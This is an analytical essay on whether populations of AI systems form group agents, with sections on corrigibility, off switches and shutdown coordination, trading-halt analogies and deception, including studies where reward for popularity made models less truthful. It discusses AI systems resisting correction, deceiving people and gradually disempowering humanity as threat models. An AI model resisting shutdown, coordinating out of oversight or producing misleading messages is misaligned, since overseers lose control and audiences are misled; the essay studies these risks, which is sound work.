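They tried the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country pollutes. The citizens benefit from some pollution at home but suffer from the world total. The researchers changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the errors with those of a forecast that assumed pollution would stay the same:

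| How each country decides | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% |
| A citizen picked at random decides | −9.3% (worse than assuming no change) |

The same citizens can look more or less like a single agent depending on how they make decisions. The 95% is unsurprising, because under that voting system the citizens' preferences add up to a formula of the same type as one citizen's, and the country acts on it. The result for random citizens points to a weakness in the test, because whoever gets picked has clear goals and the forecaster doesn't know who it will be.

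A firm usually passes Dennett's test, since you can predict a lot about it by assuming it wants profit. A market often passes too, and so do the 100 AI systems. But the goal we ascribe to a crowd may predict only one kind of choice. If the drivers really wanted to lower the potential, they would campaign for the link that makes their trips longer. By contrast, a firm that wants profit will change its prices, lobby, sue and move its factories.

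A group can sometimes have a broader goal that none of its parts has. Many AI systems that learn from rewards consist of an actor and a critic. The actor chooses whichever action the critic rates most highly, and the critic adjusts its ratings to match the rewards. Neither part has the goal of getting a high reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with one decision, the pair acts exactly like a single agent with that goal. Someone who checked the parts separately could miss that the system has an incentive to influence its surroundings. However, an engineer designed the actor and critic to work together, and nobody does this for a market or for thousands of AI systems that belong to different people.

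### Does the group make up its own mind?

As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate it (desires), and a way of processing both. Its members needn't share those beliefs or desires. On this account, a group doesn't count as an agent just because treating it as one yields good predictions.

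Such a group needs a way to keep its judgements consistent, and voting on every question doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three directors agree to open a factory only if it would be both safe and profitable. One thinks it would be both, another thinks it would be safe but unprofitable, and the third thinks it would be profitable but unsafe. A majority then believes the factory would be safe and a majority believes it would be profitable, but a majority votes against opening it. The board could stay consistent by voting only on safety and profitability and letting those results decide whether to open the factory. It would then open a factory that two of the three directors oppose, so the judgement belongs to the board in a way that the potential function never belonged to the drivers.

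Most firms pass this test at least roughly, because they have boards, accounts and written policies, and someone whose job is to notice when these conflict. A market doesn't pass, because although its prices combine a lot of information, it has no procedure for deciding what is true or for finding and correcting contradictions.

A population of separately deployed AI systems fails for the same reason, however clever each system is. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) points out that agents may together hold enough information to solve a task and still fail, because the information never reaches all of them or because they accept evidence that isn't independent. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, 50 copies of a model could settle on a majority opinion. But the copies considered each pair of opinions separately, so nothing prevented the group from supporting one opinion and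 later supporting another that contradicts it.

Rules for reporting, checking and sharing information can change this, and AI systems may be able to set up such rules themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 organised themselves, divided up the work and pursued a shared goal. This made them much closer to a group agent than any market is.

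Whether a group is organised in this way matters for the law. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups can be responsible for what they do, beyond the responsibility of their members, and that this supports holding corporations liable in civil and even criminal law. He thinks group responsibility may also fill some of the gaps left when a group causes harm and its members' individual shares of responsibility don't add up to enough. This is a promising way to deal with a firm that runs a thousand AI systems, but it doesn't help if each system is run by a different firm, unless the firms are organised too. Some philosophers doubt the whole approach. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts it with research on how human beings evolved to coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist.

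### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change it on learning that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so the test doesn't count it as an agent with the goal of stopping the water.

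Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same about most AI systems trained by trial and error, which would behave differently only after retraining.

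A crowd can also adapt without a designer, as the drivers did when they moved after the long road got faster. The causal test is more useful than Dennett's here because it can also show which effects a group responds to. An investigator can change one effect of the group's behaviour, leave the others alone, and see how the group responds.

In Roughgarden's variant of the traffic example, the short road takes *x*¹⁰ hours instead of *x*, so it is slow only when almost full. If 79% of the drivers took it and the rest took the long road, the average trip would last about 17 minutes. But everyone still takes the short road and travels for an hour. The crowd behaves just as before, even though this now wastes 43 minutes per driver instead of 15, so it can't have been trying to save total time.

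The same method works for the 100 users. Suppose each action does 200 units of harm instead of 5. Each user's share of the harm from their own system's action is then 2, less than the 3 they gain from it, so every system acts and every user ends at 3 − 200 = −197. The systems stop only when the harm from one action exceeds 300. They would also act if there were no harm at all, whereas someone who wanted to hurt the users would then have no reason to act. The group therefore isn't aiming at the harm, even in the as-if sense, and it takes account of only a hundredth of it.

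The causal test doesn't settle whether a group is one agent or many. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on which variables the researcher includes. A model with a separate variable for every driver contains many agents who each want a short trip, while a model with only the overall split could contain a single agent that wants to lower the potential. The researchers also hope to correct what they consider a mistake in their method, which merges a human and a robot into one agent if the two share a goal.

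*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method relies on a distinction Kenton and colleagues don't define, between ordinary variables, such as which way a mouse runs, and "mechanisms", such as the rule by which the mouse chooses. A researcher can describe essentially the same situation with or without mechanisms, and the method finds an agent in one version but not the other. Tom Everitt, one of the method's inventors, wrote under a forum post by zac_kenton that the work's main value is to clarify concepts, and that it is almost irrelevant whether it leads to practical algorithms. Clarifying concepts seems enough for thought experiments like the ones above, but a regulator couldn't yet use the method to decide whether a real population of AI systems has become an agent.

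Whether such a population has a goal of its own depends a lot on who trains the systems. If one company's model runs most of them and the company retrains it when it sees what they do together, the company and its systems may well count as one agent. If the systems come from many developers, customers drop the ones that serve them badly, so the population still adapts, but to what those customers notice and pay for. For example, sellers who choose among pricing models will respond to a fall in profits but have no similar reason to respond to a loss for buyers.

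Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts adapts to anything. For example, a building full of thermostats won't start to pursue a goal. This offers little reassurance about today's AI agents, which often adapt to one another, as the pricing agents did when a rival cut its price.

### Markets as misaligned superintelligences

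People sometimes describe markets, corporations or ideologies as misaligned superintelligences that already exist, and there are serious ideas behind the comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a University of Oxford workshop announcement, calls group agency a sort of artificial agency, because people create and shape corporations, which plausibly have agency beyond that of their members. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) also treats organised groups and AI systems as two kinds of non-human, goal-directed agents that raise some of the same moral and regulatory problems.

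The best argument for the comparison is that it draws attention to selection. In Critch's production web, which he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, companies that grow quickly take business from companies that don't. Eventually the economy looks as if growth were its goal, even if no owner cared about growth for its own sake. An ideology that leads its followers to recruit others also tends to spread, whether or not it benefits those who hold it. Someone who looks only for a person with bad intentions may find nobody and conclude that there is no problem. AI researchers are used to this kind of mistake because training also keeps whatever scores well, which can differ from what anyone intended.

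But the word "superintelligence" suggests a planner. One could negotiate with a planner, explain the harm and hope that it cares, or perhaps edit its values. These approaches don't work on the crowd of drivers, because nobody can accept an offer on its behalf and its formula isn't stored anywhere. A toll worth half an hour on the short road would produce the even split, and it would change the potential function without changing what any driver wants.

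A planner would also foresee that the new link makes every trip longer and would leave it empty, whereas each driver in the crowd takes whatever route is fastest now. So not every fear about a superintelligent AI carries over, such as the fear that it might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Selection can favour companies that do such things, but the market itself doesn't plan ahead.

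The comparison fits corporations better than markets. A corporation has a board that can negotiate, a charter that its owners can amend, and assets that a court can seize. Even so, changing one corporation's goals may achieve little if a competitor takes over its customers. How well the comparison fits an ideology depends on whether the ideology has an organisation. A government can reach an agreement with a party or a church, but not with a set of ideas that people share online.

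Most populations of AI systems are now more like the drivers than like a board, but this could change quickly if the systems can exchange messages or share a memory. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their framework could help check for this change in AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two systems argue against each other so that a judge can find out which is right. Debate works only while the two remain opponents, because if they begin to pursue a shared goal, the judge may still hear a convincing argument between them.

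## Corrigibility: who can correct or stop a process that nobody runs

Even if a population of AI systems has no goal that anyone could edit, people might still be able to stop it. Researchers try to guarantee this for a single system by making it corrigible, meaning that its principals can correct it or shut it down without resistance. But thousands of systems with different owners could all be corrigible while the harm they do together continues. Someone has to correct them, and researchers use "corrigible" in at least three ways that imply different answers about who.

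### Three meanings of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues use "corrigible" narrowly, for a system that doesn't resist correction, and the people correcting it are always "the programmers". The programmers keep control of everything their own work produces, including any systems that their system builds. They have no control over systems that other people built, which in Critch's production web are most of the systems a company deals with.

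This narrow problem looks more solvable than it did in 2015. Nayebi (2026) restates the original conditions and proposes a set of values that meets them. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to make a corrigible version of nearly any goal without losing performance. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block an update without penalty. It receives that predicted reward when it accepts the update, so it gains nothing by resisting.

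These methods still need a person to request changes or give instructions. *Corrigibility Transformation* is about changes requested through "designated channels", and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe an agent that follows a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing them. They show that their version of corrigibility protects the user from harm. That is valuable if stopping the system makes the user safe, but when harm is diffuse, everyone else's systems keep running.

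Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, uses the term much more broadly. He wants AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, fix his mistakes, stay informed, and acquire resources and keep effective control of them. Such a system needn't be perfect from the start. Even if it knows only roughly what its overseer wants, it knows that the overseer would like it to do better, so it will help correct its remaining faults. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than balancing on a beam.

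I see no reason to expect such a ravine for a whole market, because a fault in Christiano's sense is a fault by one overseer's standards. A market could drift away from what people want without any system making a mistake by its own overseer's standards, so no system would have anything to correct. One item on Christiano's list, helping the user acquire resources, even adds to the pressure, because it makes life harder for that user's competitors.

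On a third view, a corrigible system is an extension of its user. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, give the example of a chef who bakes a chocolate cake. A chef who cared only about the cake could wreck the oven once the cake was done. A chef who bakes it for the sake of a restaurant leaves the oven working, keeps the counter clear and puts the eggs back where the other chefs will find them. A corrigible AI would similarly behave like part of a larger agent, and the user would decide what the whole agent does.

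A commenter objected that the chefs get along because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Wentworth and Lorell hope the idea extends beyond such cases. Almost everyone in the restaurant needs clean plates and money, so an AI system that avoided making such things scarcer would seldom get in anyone's way. Another commenter compared this to obeying a complete set of prices, including a price for polluting.

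In the 100-user example from the comparison with market failure, a system like this would count the 4.95 units of harm that its action does to the other users, so it wouldn't act. But its user would be 2.95 units worse off and would have a reason to replace it with a less considerate system. So a system can't be purely an extension of its user and also treat strangers as one chef treats another, unless the user wants it to.

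### Would corrigible AI prevent disempowerment?

In a February 2025 forum discussion, John Wentworth claimed that gradual disempowerment was exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility would solve. By corrigibility he meant that an AI acts as an extension of its user, and he explicitly excluded Christiano's version. He compared using such an AI to having prosthetic legs, and using an independent agent to being carried in a sedan chair. If everyone's AI is an extension of them, people become more capable and aren't replaced. Wentworth admitted that nobody is close to a technical plan for this.

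The claim does answer part of Critch's story, since a board wouldn't have to choose between control and speed if its AI system were an extension of the board.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, agreed with Wentworth but pointed out that the researchers who proposed gradual disempowerment would not. David Duvenaud, one of those researchers, confirmed this. He wrote that they claim even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He wasn't certain, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

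Duvenaud's first example was an arms race between governments that each have an AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race. They might also compete to make the first binding threat, and the weaker ones might reject a complicated power-sharing deal because they feared losing out later.

In his other example, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some have human representatives who sincerely take their side, but the representatives can't earn as much as the people in the city who care only about their own growth. Companies bid for the forest, the government taxes it, and eventually even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

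I think the monkeys are a better argument about inequality than about collective action. They lose mainly because they have little to bargain with, and an AI that acts as an extension of someone with no leverage doesn't have much leverage either. Other participants in these debates raised the same problem. One asked what a loyal AI is supposed to do for a labourer who has no hope of competing with robots. Another asked why a person's single representative wouldn't lose to a government running tens of thousands of better ones.

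The collective action problem is separate and can occur among equals. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud says that ordinary competition creates a race to the bottom even if your personal AI is perfectly aligned with you.

### One hundred off switches

Suppose each of the 100 users has an off switch that works instantly. While all the systems are acting, every user is at −2. Everyone would rise to 0 if they all switched off, but a user who switches off alone falls to −4.95, so nobody uses the switch.

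The users could agree to switch off together, but then each would gain 2.95 by secretly switching back on. AI systems might solve this by making commitments to one another, but corrigibility can undermine those commitments. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that if people can override any promise their AI system makes, no other system can trust that promise more than it trusts the person. The reply was that a "treaty AI", which enforces an agreement between two parties, could not be corrigible by either of them. It might be corrigible by some judiciary instead, but someone would have to set up that judiciary, which raises the same questions again.

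Now suppose the users have come to depend on their systems and have dismissed the people who used to do the work, so stopping costs each user an extra *d*. If they all stop together, each ends at −*d* instead of 0. With *d* = 1 this is still better than the −2 from continuing, but with *d* = 3 it is worse, and even a perfectly coordinated shutdown would hurt everyone this year. If the harm recurs every year and the users pay *d* only once, then users who can survive the first year are better off by the end of the second, when continuing would have left them at −4.

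So there are at least four different reasons why people might fail to stop a harmful process:

- The AI system resists. This is the problem that corrigibility research addresses.
- The owner won't act alone, because rivals would carry on. An enforceable agreement or a charge for the harm could change that.
- Stopping costs too much because people depend on the system. They would have to keep alternatives in working order, which is expensive while nothing is wrong.
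- Nobody has authority over all the systems, so nobody can order a joint shutdown or enforce an agreement about one.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) assumes that people can switch AI systems off. Duvenaud, Kulveit and two of their co-authors mentored the project. GideonF defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing the ability to meaningfully influence the state and direction of civilisation, a more extreme outcome than a fall in people's share of wealth. This could still happen if shutdown becomes too costly, if a human veto makes a firm uncompetitive, or if people never coordinate well enough. These routes closely match the last three obstacles. GideonF also lists "legal lock in" and people voluntarily handing power to AI systems, in which case they wouldn't want to shut the systems down.

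Good engineering can also make a process harder to stop. *Can't we just unplug it?* explains that software engineers consider having a single point of failure a devastating criticism of a design, so they add backups and error correction. A hospital that relies on an AI system would want these protections, but adding them removes the one place where somebody could have switched the whole system off.

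The lack of authority isn't new. In the forum debates, one participant observed that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a particular company turn off a data centre, because the law protects the company. Another replied that a large enough majority in the US Congress could pass a law requiring the shutdown. That seems right, but passing a law takes time, and it would apply only within the US.

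### What a controller needs

Engineers have long worried about accidents in which nothing breaks. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT system safety researcher Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, and accidents as failures to control that system. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The sensors in its legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they would. The software most likely treated this signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still high above the ground. The sensors behaved normally and the software followed its specification, but their interaction probably caused the crash.

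Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that anyone who wants to control a process must meet:

1. A goal, such as a limit that the process must not cross.
2. Means of action that can change what the process does.
3. Feedback about the state the process is in.
4. A model of the process that is accurate enough to predict what an action will do.

Here, a population of AI systems is controllable if some person or institution meets Leveson's four conditions for the population as a whole. Control engineers also use "controllability" in a narrower mathematical sense, for whether some input can move a system from any state to any other. Unlike corrigibility, controllability as defined here doesn't require the population to be an agent that might resist or cooperate. Corrigibility contributes to the second condition by giving each owner a means of action over one system, but it doesn't supply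 a goal for the whole population, information about it, or a reason to act.

For the automated firms, which conditions can be met depends on who is trying to meet them. A board has a goal for its own company and can shut that company down. Its feedback gets worse when it stops holding meetings, and it probably has no good model of the economy. Even a perfect model wouldn't help it much, because it can act only on its own company.

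A government has much stronger means of action inside its borders. It can tax, license and forbid, although in one of Critch's versions businesses move to countries with looser rules. It has some feedback, since statistics offices publish labour's share of income and consumers' share of spending, but these figures arrive months late and show little about who really makes decisions. Its model is weak because economists don't yet know whether laid-off workers will end up poorer, so they can't be sure whether a tax on automation would help.

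The most obvious thing missing is a goal. Competition authorities look at prices, which keep falling in Critch's story, and no agency is responsible for keeping people's influence over the economy above some level. A government could set such a goal by law, but if firms can leave, no country alone could meet the second condition, having the means to act on it. I think the world as a whole therefore lacks both the goal and the means, while it has feedback and a model, though both are poor.

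Delay also matters, because Davidson hopes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can respond to problems as they appear, and that depends on how fast they notice them. Suppose the share of firms unable to operate without AI doubles every year. If regulators notice at 5%, and a shutdown would do too much damage at 40%, they have three years to act. If the share doubles every four months, they have one year. Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, which might manage a complicated situation better than people can. Handing over control may improve the model and the feedback, but it also makes people more dependent on AI.

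### How exchanges stop a crash

Stock and futures exchanges sometimes stop a process that nobody runs. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the official report on how it happened.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that set the pace of sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the price fell by more than 5%.

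At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The exchange met all four of Leveson's conditions. It had a limit on how far a burst of orders could push the price, it could see every order, and it could stop matching them because all trading in that contract passed through its computers. Its model was simply that buyers may come back after a pause. The exchange didn't need to know who had caused the fall, which people were still arguing about years later. In 2015, US authorities accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash with orders he planned to cancel.

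This crash may not have been a diffuse harm in the strict sense, since it might not have happened without the one large sale. But the pause would have worked the same way if a thousand small sellers had started the fall.

Individual shares fared worse. They trade on many competing exchanges, and the five-second pause in Chicago didn't cover them. Many automated traders had withdrawn from the market, and some shares briefly sold for a cent and others for $100,000. A 10% fall in the Dow Jones index would have triggered a market-wide halt, but the index fell by only about 9%. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below what the shares had been trading at just before.

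Regulators responded by making the halts apply everywhere. Under rules in force since 2013, if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading stops on every US stock exchange for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%, unless the fall happens near the end of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. If a single stock stays at the edge of a price band around its recent average for 15 seconds, trading in it stops everywhere for five minutes.

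The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A pause can interrupt a panic among traders but not the spread of a virus, so these further falls don't really count as a failure of the rule.

A badly designed trading halt can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Traders who saw the limit coming rushed to sell before it took effect. The market closed early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities dropped the rule. They had a goal, feedback and plenty of power, but their model of how traders would react was wrong.

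### Why few AI systems can be halted this way

A trading halt relies on a place that all trades go through, a number everyone can see, and an authority that can order a stop. It also helps that a pause is fairly safe and that exchanges can cancel trades afterwards.

Job applications have almost none of this. Applicants use many different AI systems and send their applications to thousands of employers. Nobody publishes a measure of how much an application still reveals about the applicant, and nobody has the authority to suspend AI writing for a week. Pricing systems are easier to watch, since prices are often public and competition authorities have legal powers. But those authorities take months or years to investigate, and they would first have to work out what the competitive price is. Pausing the automated firms might itself be a disaster if people needed them for food and electricity.

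Corrigibility probably applies best to a group of AI agents that all use one marketplace or all run on one company's servers. The operator can count the agents' actions and can slow the agents down or cut them off. It can't do this to agents that run on somebody else's hardware, including agents run by people who have downloaded an open model.

Automatic halts can also miss slow harms. The US market-wide halts compare today's prices with yesterday's, so an index that fell by 6% every day for ten days would lose 46% of its value (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54) without triggering one. A rule to catch gradual disempowerment would have to compare the present with a fixed year in the past, and somebody would have to choose that year.

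### A few governments as the corrector

Shulman and Davidson would reply that we don't need an exchange, because a few states and companies control most advanced AI and could make the corrections themselves. This is a serious answer to the lack of authority, and it is the basis of a concrete proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. A summary of its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an option called "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries jointly build the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous AI systems and, if necessary, halt all frontier development.

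Such a switch would work best on the development of new models, which only a few companies can afford, but diffuse harm comes from deployment, which involves millions of users and firms. One participant in the disempowerment debate asked how anyone who thinks we can't coordinate to pause development expects us to coordinate to stop deployment. Development and deployment partly overlap, since the companies that develop the models also run many of them. But governments would still need a reason to act, and climate change shows that a detailed expert warning may not be enough when the harm is slow and falls unevenly.

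The larger worry is that a government could use the switch to make demands of individual users. Dependence on the systems makes people reluctant to stop them all, but it also gives great power to anyone who can stop them one at a time. In the 100-user example, a user who loses access while everyone else keeps it falls from −2 to −4.95 − *d*, so whoever controls that user's switch can demand up to 2.95 + *d* for leaving it on. With *d* = 3 this is 5.95, about twice as much as if the user didn't depend on the system.

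Corrigible AI offers no protection against this, because it obeys whoever is in charge. Max Harms, a researcher who proposes training AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, told Wiblin in another interview that his plan is "extremely dangerous". The interview's summary calls the resulting agents "amoral". A government could also require every personal AI to put loyalty to the law first, and then rewrite the law. The summary of the institute's proposal describes a "US National Project", in which the United States races to build superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide. The United States could then correct everyone else's AI systems without anyone else being able to correct its own.

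Sharing the switch reduces this danger but makes it harder to use. Suppose five governments share it. In a real emergency each wants a shutdown with probability 80%, and at other times each wants one, out of error or self-interest, with probability 20%. If they decide independently, the chances of a shutdown are:

| Votes needed | In a real emergency | When there is no emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 67% |
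| Any three | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

A majority rule looks by far the best here, although allied governments wouldn't decide independently and nobody knows the real probabilities. The 7% rule for trading halts gives nobody much discretion, because the threshold is public, it applies to every trader, and the halt ends after 15 minutes. A shutdown rule for AI could copy these features as a further safeguard, if governments could agree on something to measure. They would also need a way to deal with a government that loses the vote and keeps its own systems running.

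## Deception: false beliefs that nobody set out to cause

People can correct a group of AI systems only if they have accurate information about what the group is doing. But they can come to believe something false even when no system is trying to fool them, and whether that counts as deception depends on the definition.

### Intention or benefit

The traditional definition of deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, but not a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who packs a bag as though going on holiday in order to catch a thief. Some philosophers would also count it as deception when a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe convinces a friend that it is, and turns out to be wrong. That case is relevant to language models, which may make a claim without any settled view of whether it is true.

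Francis Ward and colleagues adapted this definition to AI systems in 2023, and Sahbane and colleagues used their version in the war game between strong and weak agents. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) explain in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that the definition leaves out accidental misleading and implies that an agent can't intentionally cause something it has no influence over. This excludes diffuse cases almost automatically. For example, employers may wrongly believe that a good job application still shows ability, but no single applicant can create or remove that belief, so no applicant intends it.

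Intention is not much use to biologists in defining deception either. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond, presumably without thinking about what those males believe. In his book *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore defined deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation, senders use it systematically, and it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain why benefit can replace intention in the definition. Selection favours signals that benefit their senders, so it is no accident that receivers keep getting misled. Philosophers call deception in this sense "functional".

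Skyrms measures the information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* as

log₂ [*P*(*q* | *m*) / *P*(*q*)]

where *P*(*q*) is the probability of *q* before the message arrives and *P*(*q* | *m*) is the probability afterwards. For example, suppose that half of all applicants are capable, and that 80% of the capable ones and 20% of the others send a letter tailored to the job. A tailored letter then raises the probability that an applicant is capable from 50% to 80%, which is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the applicant is in fact not capable, the letter has moved the employer's estimate the wrong way, and Skyrms counts it as misinformation. If everyone sends a tailored letter, the probability stays at 50% and the letter carries no information at all.

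### A line of honest agents

Suppose AI agents in a long line choose, one after another, between two answers, only one of which is true. Each agent has a private clue that is right two times in three, and can see the earlier agents' choices but not their clues. Each picks the answer that the evidence favours, and follows its own clue if the evidence is balanced.

The first agent follows its clue. So does the second, because even if its clue contradicts the first agent's choice, the evidence is only balanced. If the first two chose the same answer, the third should choose it too, whatever its own clue suggests, since two clues outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third agent's choice, because the third would have copied in any case, so the fourth copies too, and so does everyone after it. If the first two disagreed, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position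 as the first.

In each pair of agents, both clues are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both are wrong with probability 1/9. The line is therefore four times as likely to settle on the true answer as on the false one, so it ends up wrong one time in five. On average it settles after fewer than four agents, and adding more agents after that doesn't change the answer.

If 101 agents pooled their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong about one time in 3,700. Even seven agents who voted without seeing one another's choices would be wrong 17% of the time, less often than the endless line.

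Economists call this an information cascade. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, a society can also get stuck on the wrong choice without anyone completely ignoring their own clue. This can happen if the chance that the next person goes against the earlier choices falls fast enough as the line grows. People in laboratory experiments often trust their own clue when, in theory, they should copy others, so real lines tend to be less stable than this one.

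Unlike the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' conformity experiments, which had only one another's opinions, the agents in this line have real evidence and use it correctly. None of them intends to mislead anyone, and none gains when a later agent gets the answer wrong. The outcome is a mistake, but it isn't deception under either definition.

The agents needn't be overconfident, because an agent that understands how the line works knows that it is wrong one time in five. The person most at risk is an outsider who sees 100 matching answers and takes them for 100 separate confirmations. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an Australian explainer about using several AI agents to check one another, describes the same mistake. Agents built on similar models share blind spots, so their agreement may only mean that they are all wrong in the same way. The explainer cites a study of more than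 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time.

### When good letters stop meaning anything

The best evidence that AI can make a signal uninformative comes from the job market. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for one-off tasks. They compared the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the period after it, up to July 2024.

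They measured how well each application fitted its job by having a language model answer nine questions about it, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description. An application nearly identical to another by the same person got no credit for tailoring. They also measured how long each applicant took to apply after opening the job post.

Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as asking for $26 less. Employers had good reason to value better letters, because they took more effort and applicants who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, the extra amount employers would pay for an applicant with a good letter fell sharply, and letters no longer predicted who would finish the work. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher scores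 tended to have taken less time.

Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to ask for more money, and without informative letters they have a harder time showing they are worth it. The simulation changes nothing else, so these figures don't measure actual hiring after ChatGPT, when AI may also have made weaker programmers better at the work.

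*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of the same site, is more reassuring. It found that employers gave more weight to applicants' past work on the site, and it found no evidence of a change in wages or in how often employers and workers matched. This doesn't refute the simulated shift from able to less able workers, because matches could be just as frequent while different people got the jobs. The lack of evidence for a wage change fits poorly with the 5% fall that Galdin and Silbert's model predicts, although the study covered only six months.

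Whether the letters are deceptive depends on whether employers have adjusted to them. Suppose everyone now sends tailored letters, but one employer still takes such a letter to mean an 80% chance that the applicant is capable. A weak applicant's letter misleads this employer and helps the applicant, and the practice spreads because it works. This is functional deception even if every sentence in the letter is true.

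Once employers catch on, the letter no longer deceives them, because their estimate stays at 50%, which is correct. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) likewise argues, in reply to Skyrms, that a signal doesn't mislead a receiver merely because it leaves the receiver less well informed than they could have been. In the simulation, employers even gain slightly (less than 1%), because lower wages more than make up for worse hires. Able freelancers, who were among the senders, lose the most. The lasting harm is therefore a loss of information, which neither definition of deception covers.

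### Training on whatever sells

Markets can also reward false messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each read both messages and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winner. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

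Afterwards, GPT-4o checked how often the messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation. The results for the version that included the audience's thoughts were:

| Task and model | Wins against its untrained self | False or misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
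| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The clearest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's sales pitches got worse by only about three or four in 1,024, less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

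The paper's summary sounds more dramatic, partly because it combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose by 5.7% in the run that produced the 6.3% gain. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age and income. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18%, but election disinformation didn't rise. So their conclusion that competition "consistently erodes alignment" is too strong. The experiment does show that rewarding popularity can make a model less truthful despite instructions to be truthful.

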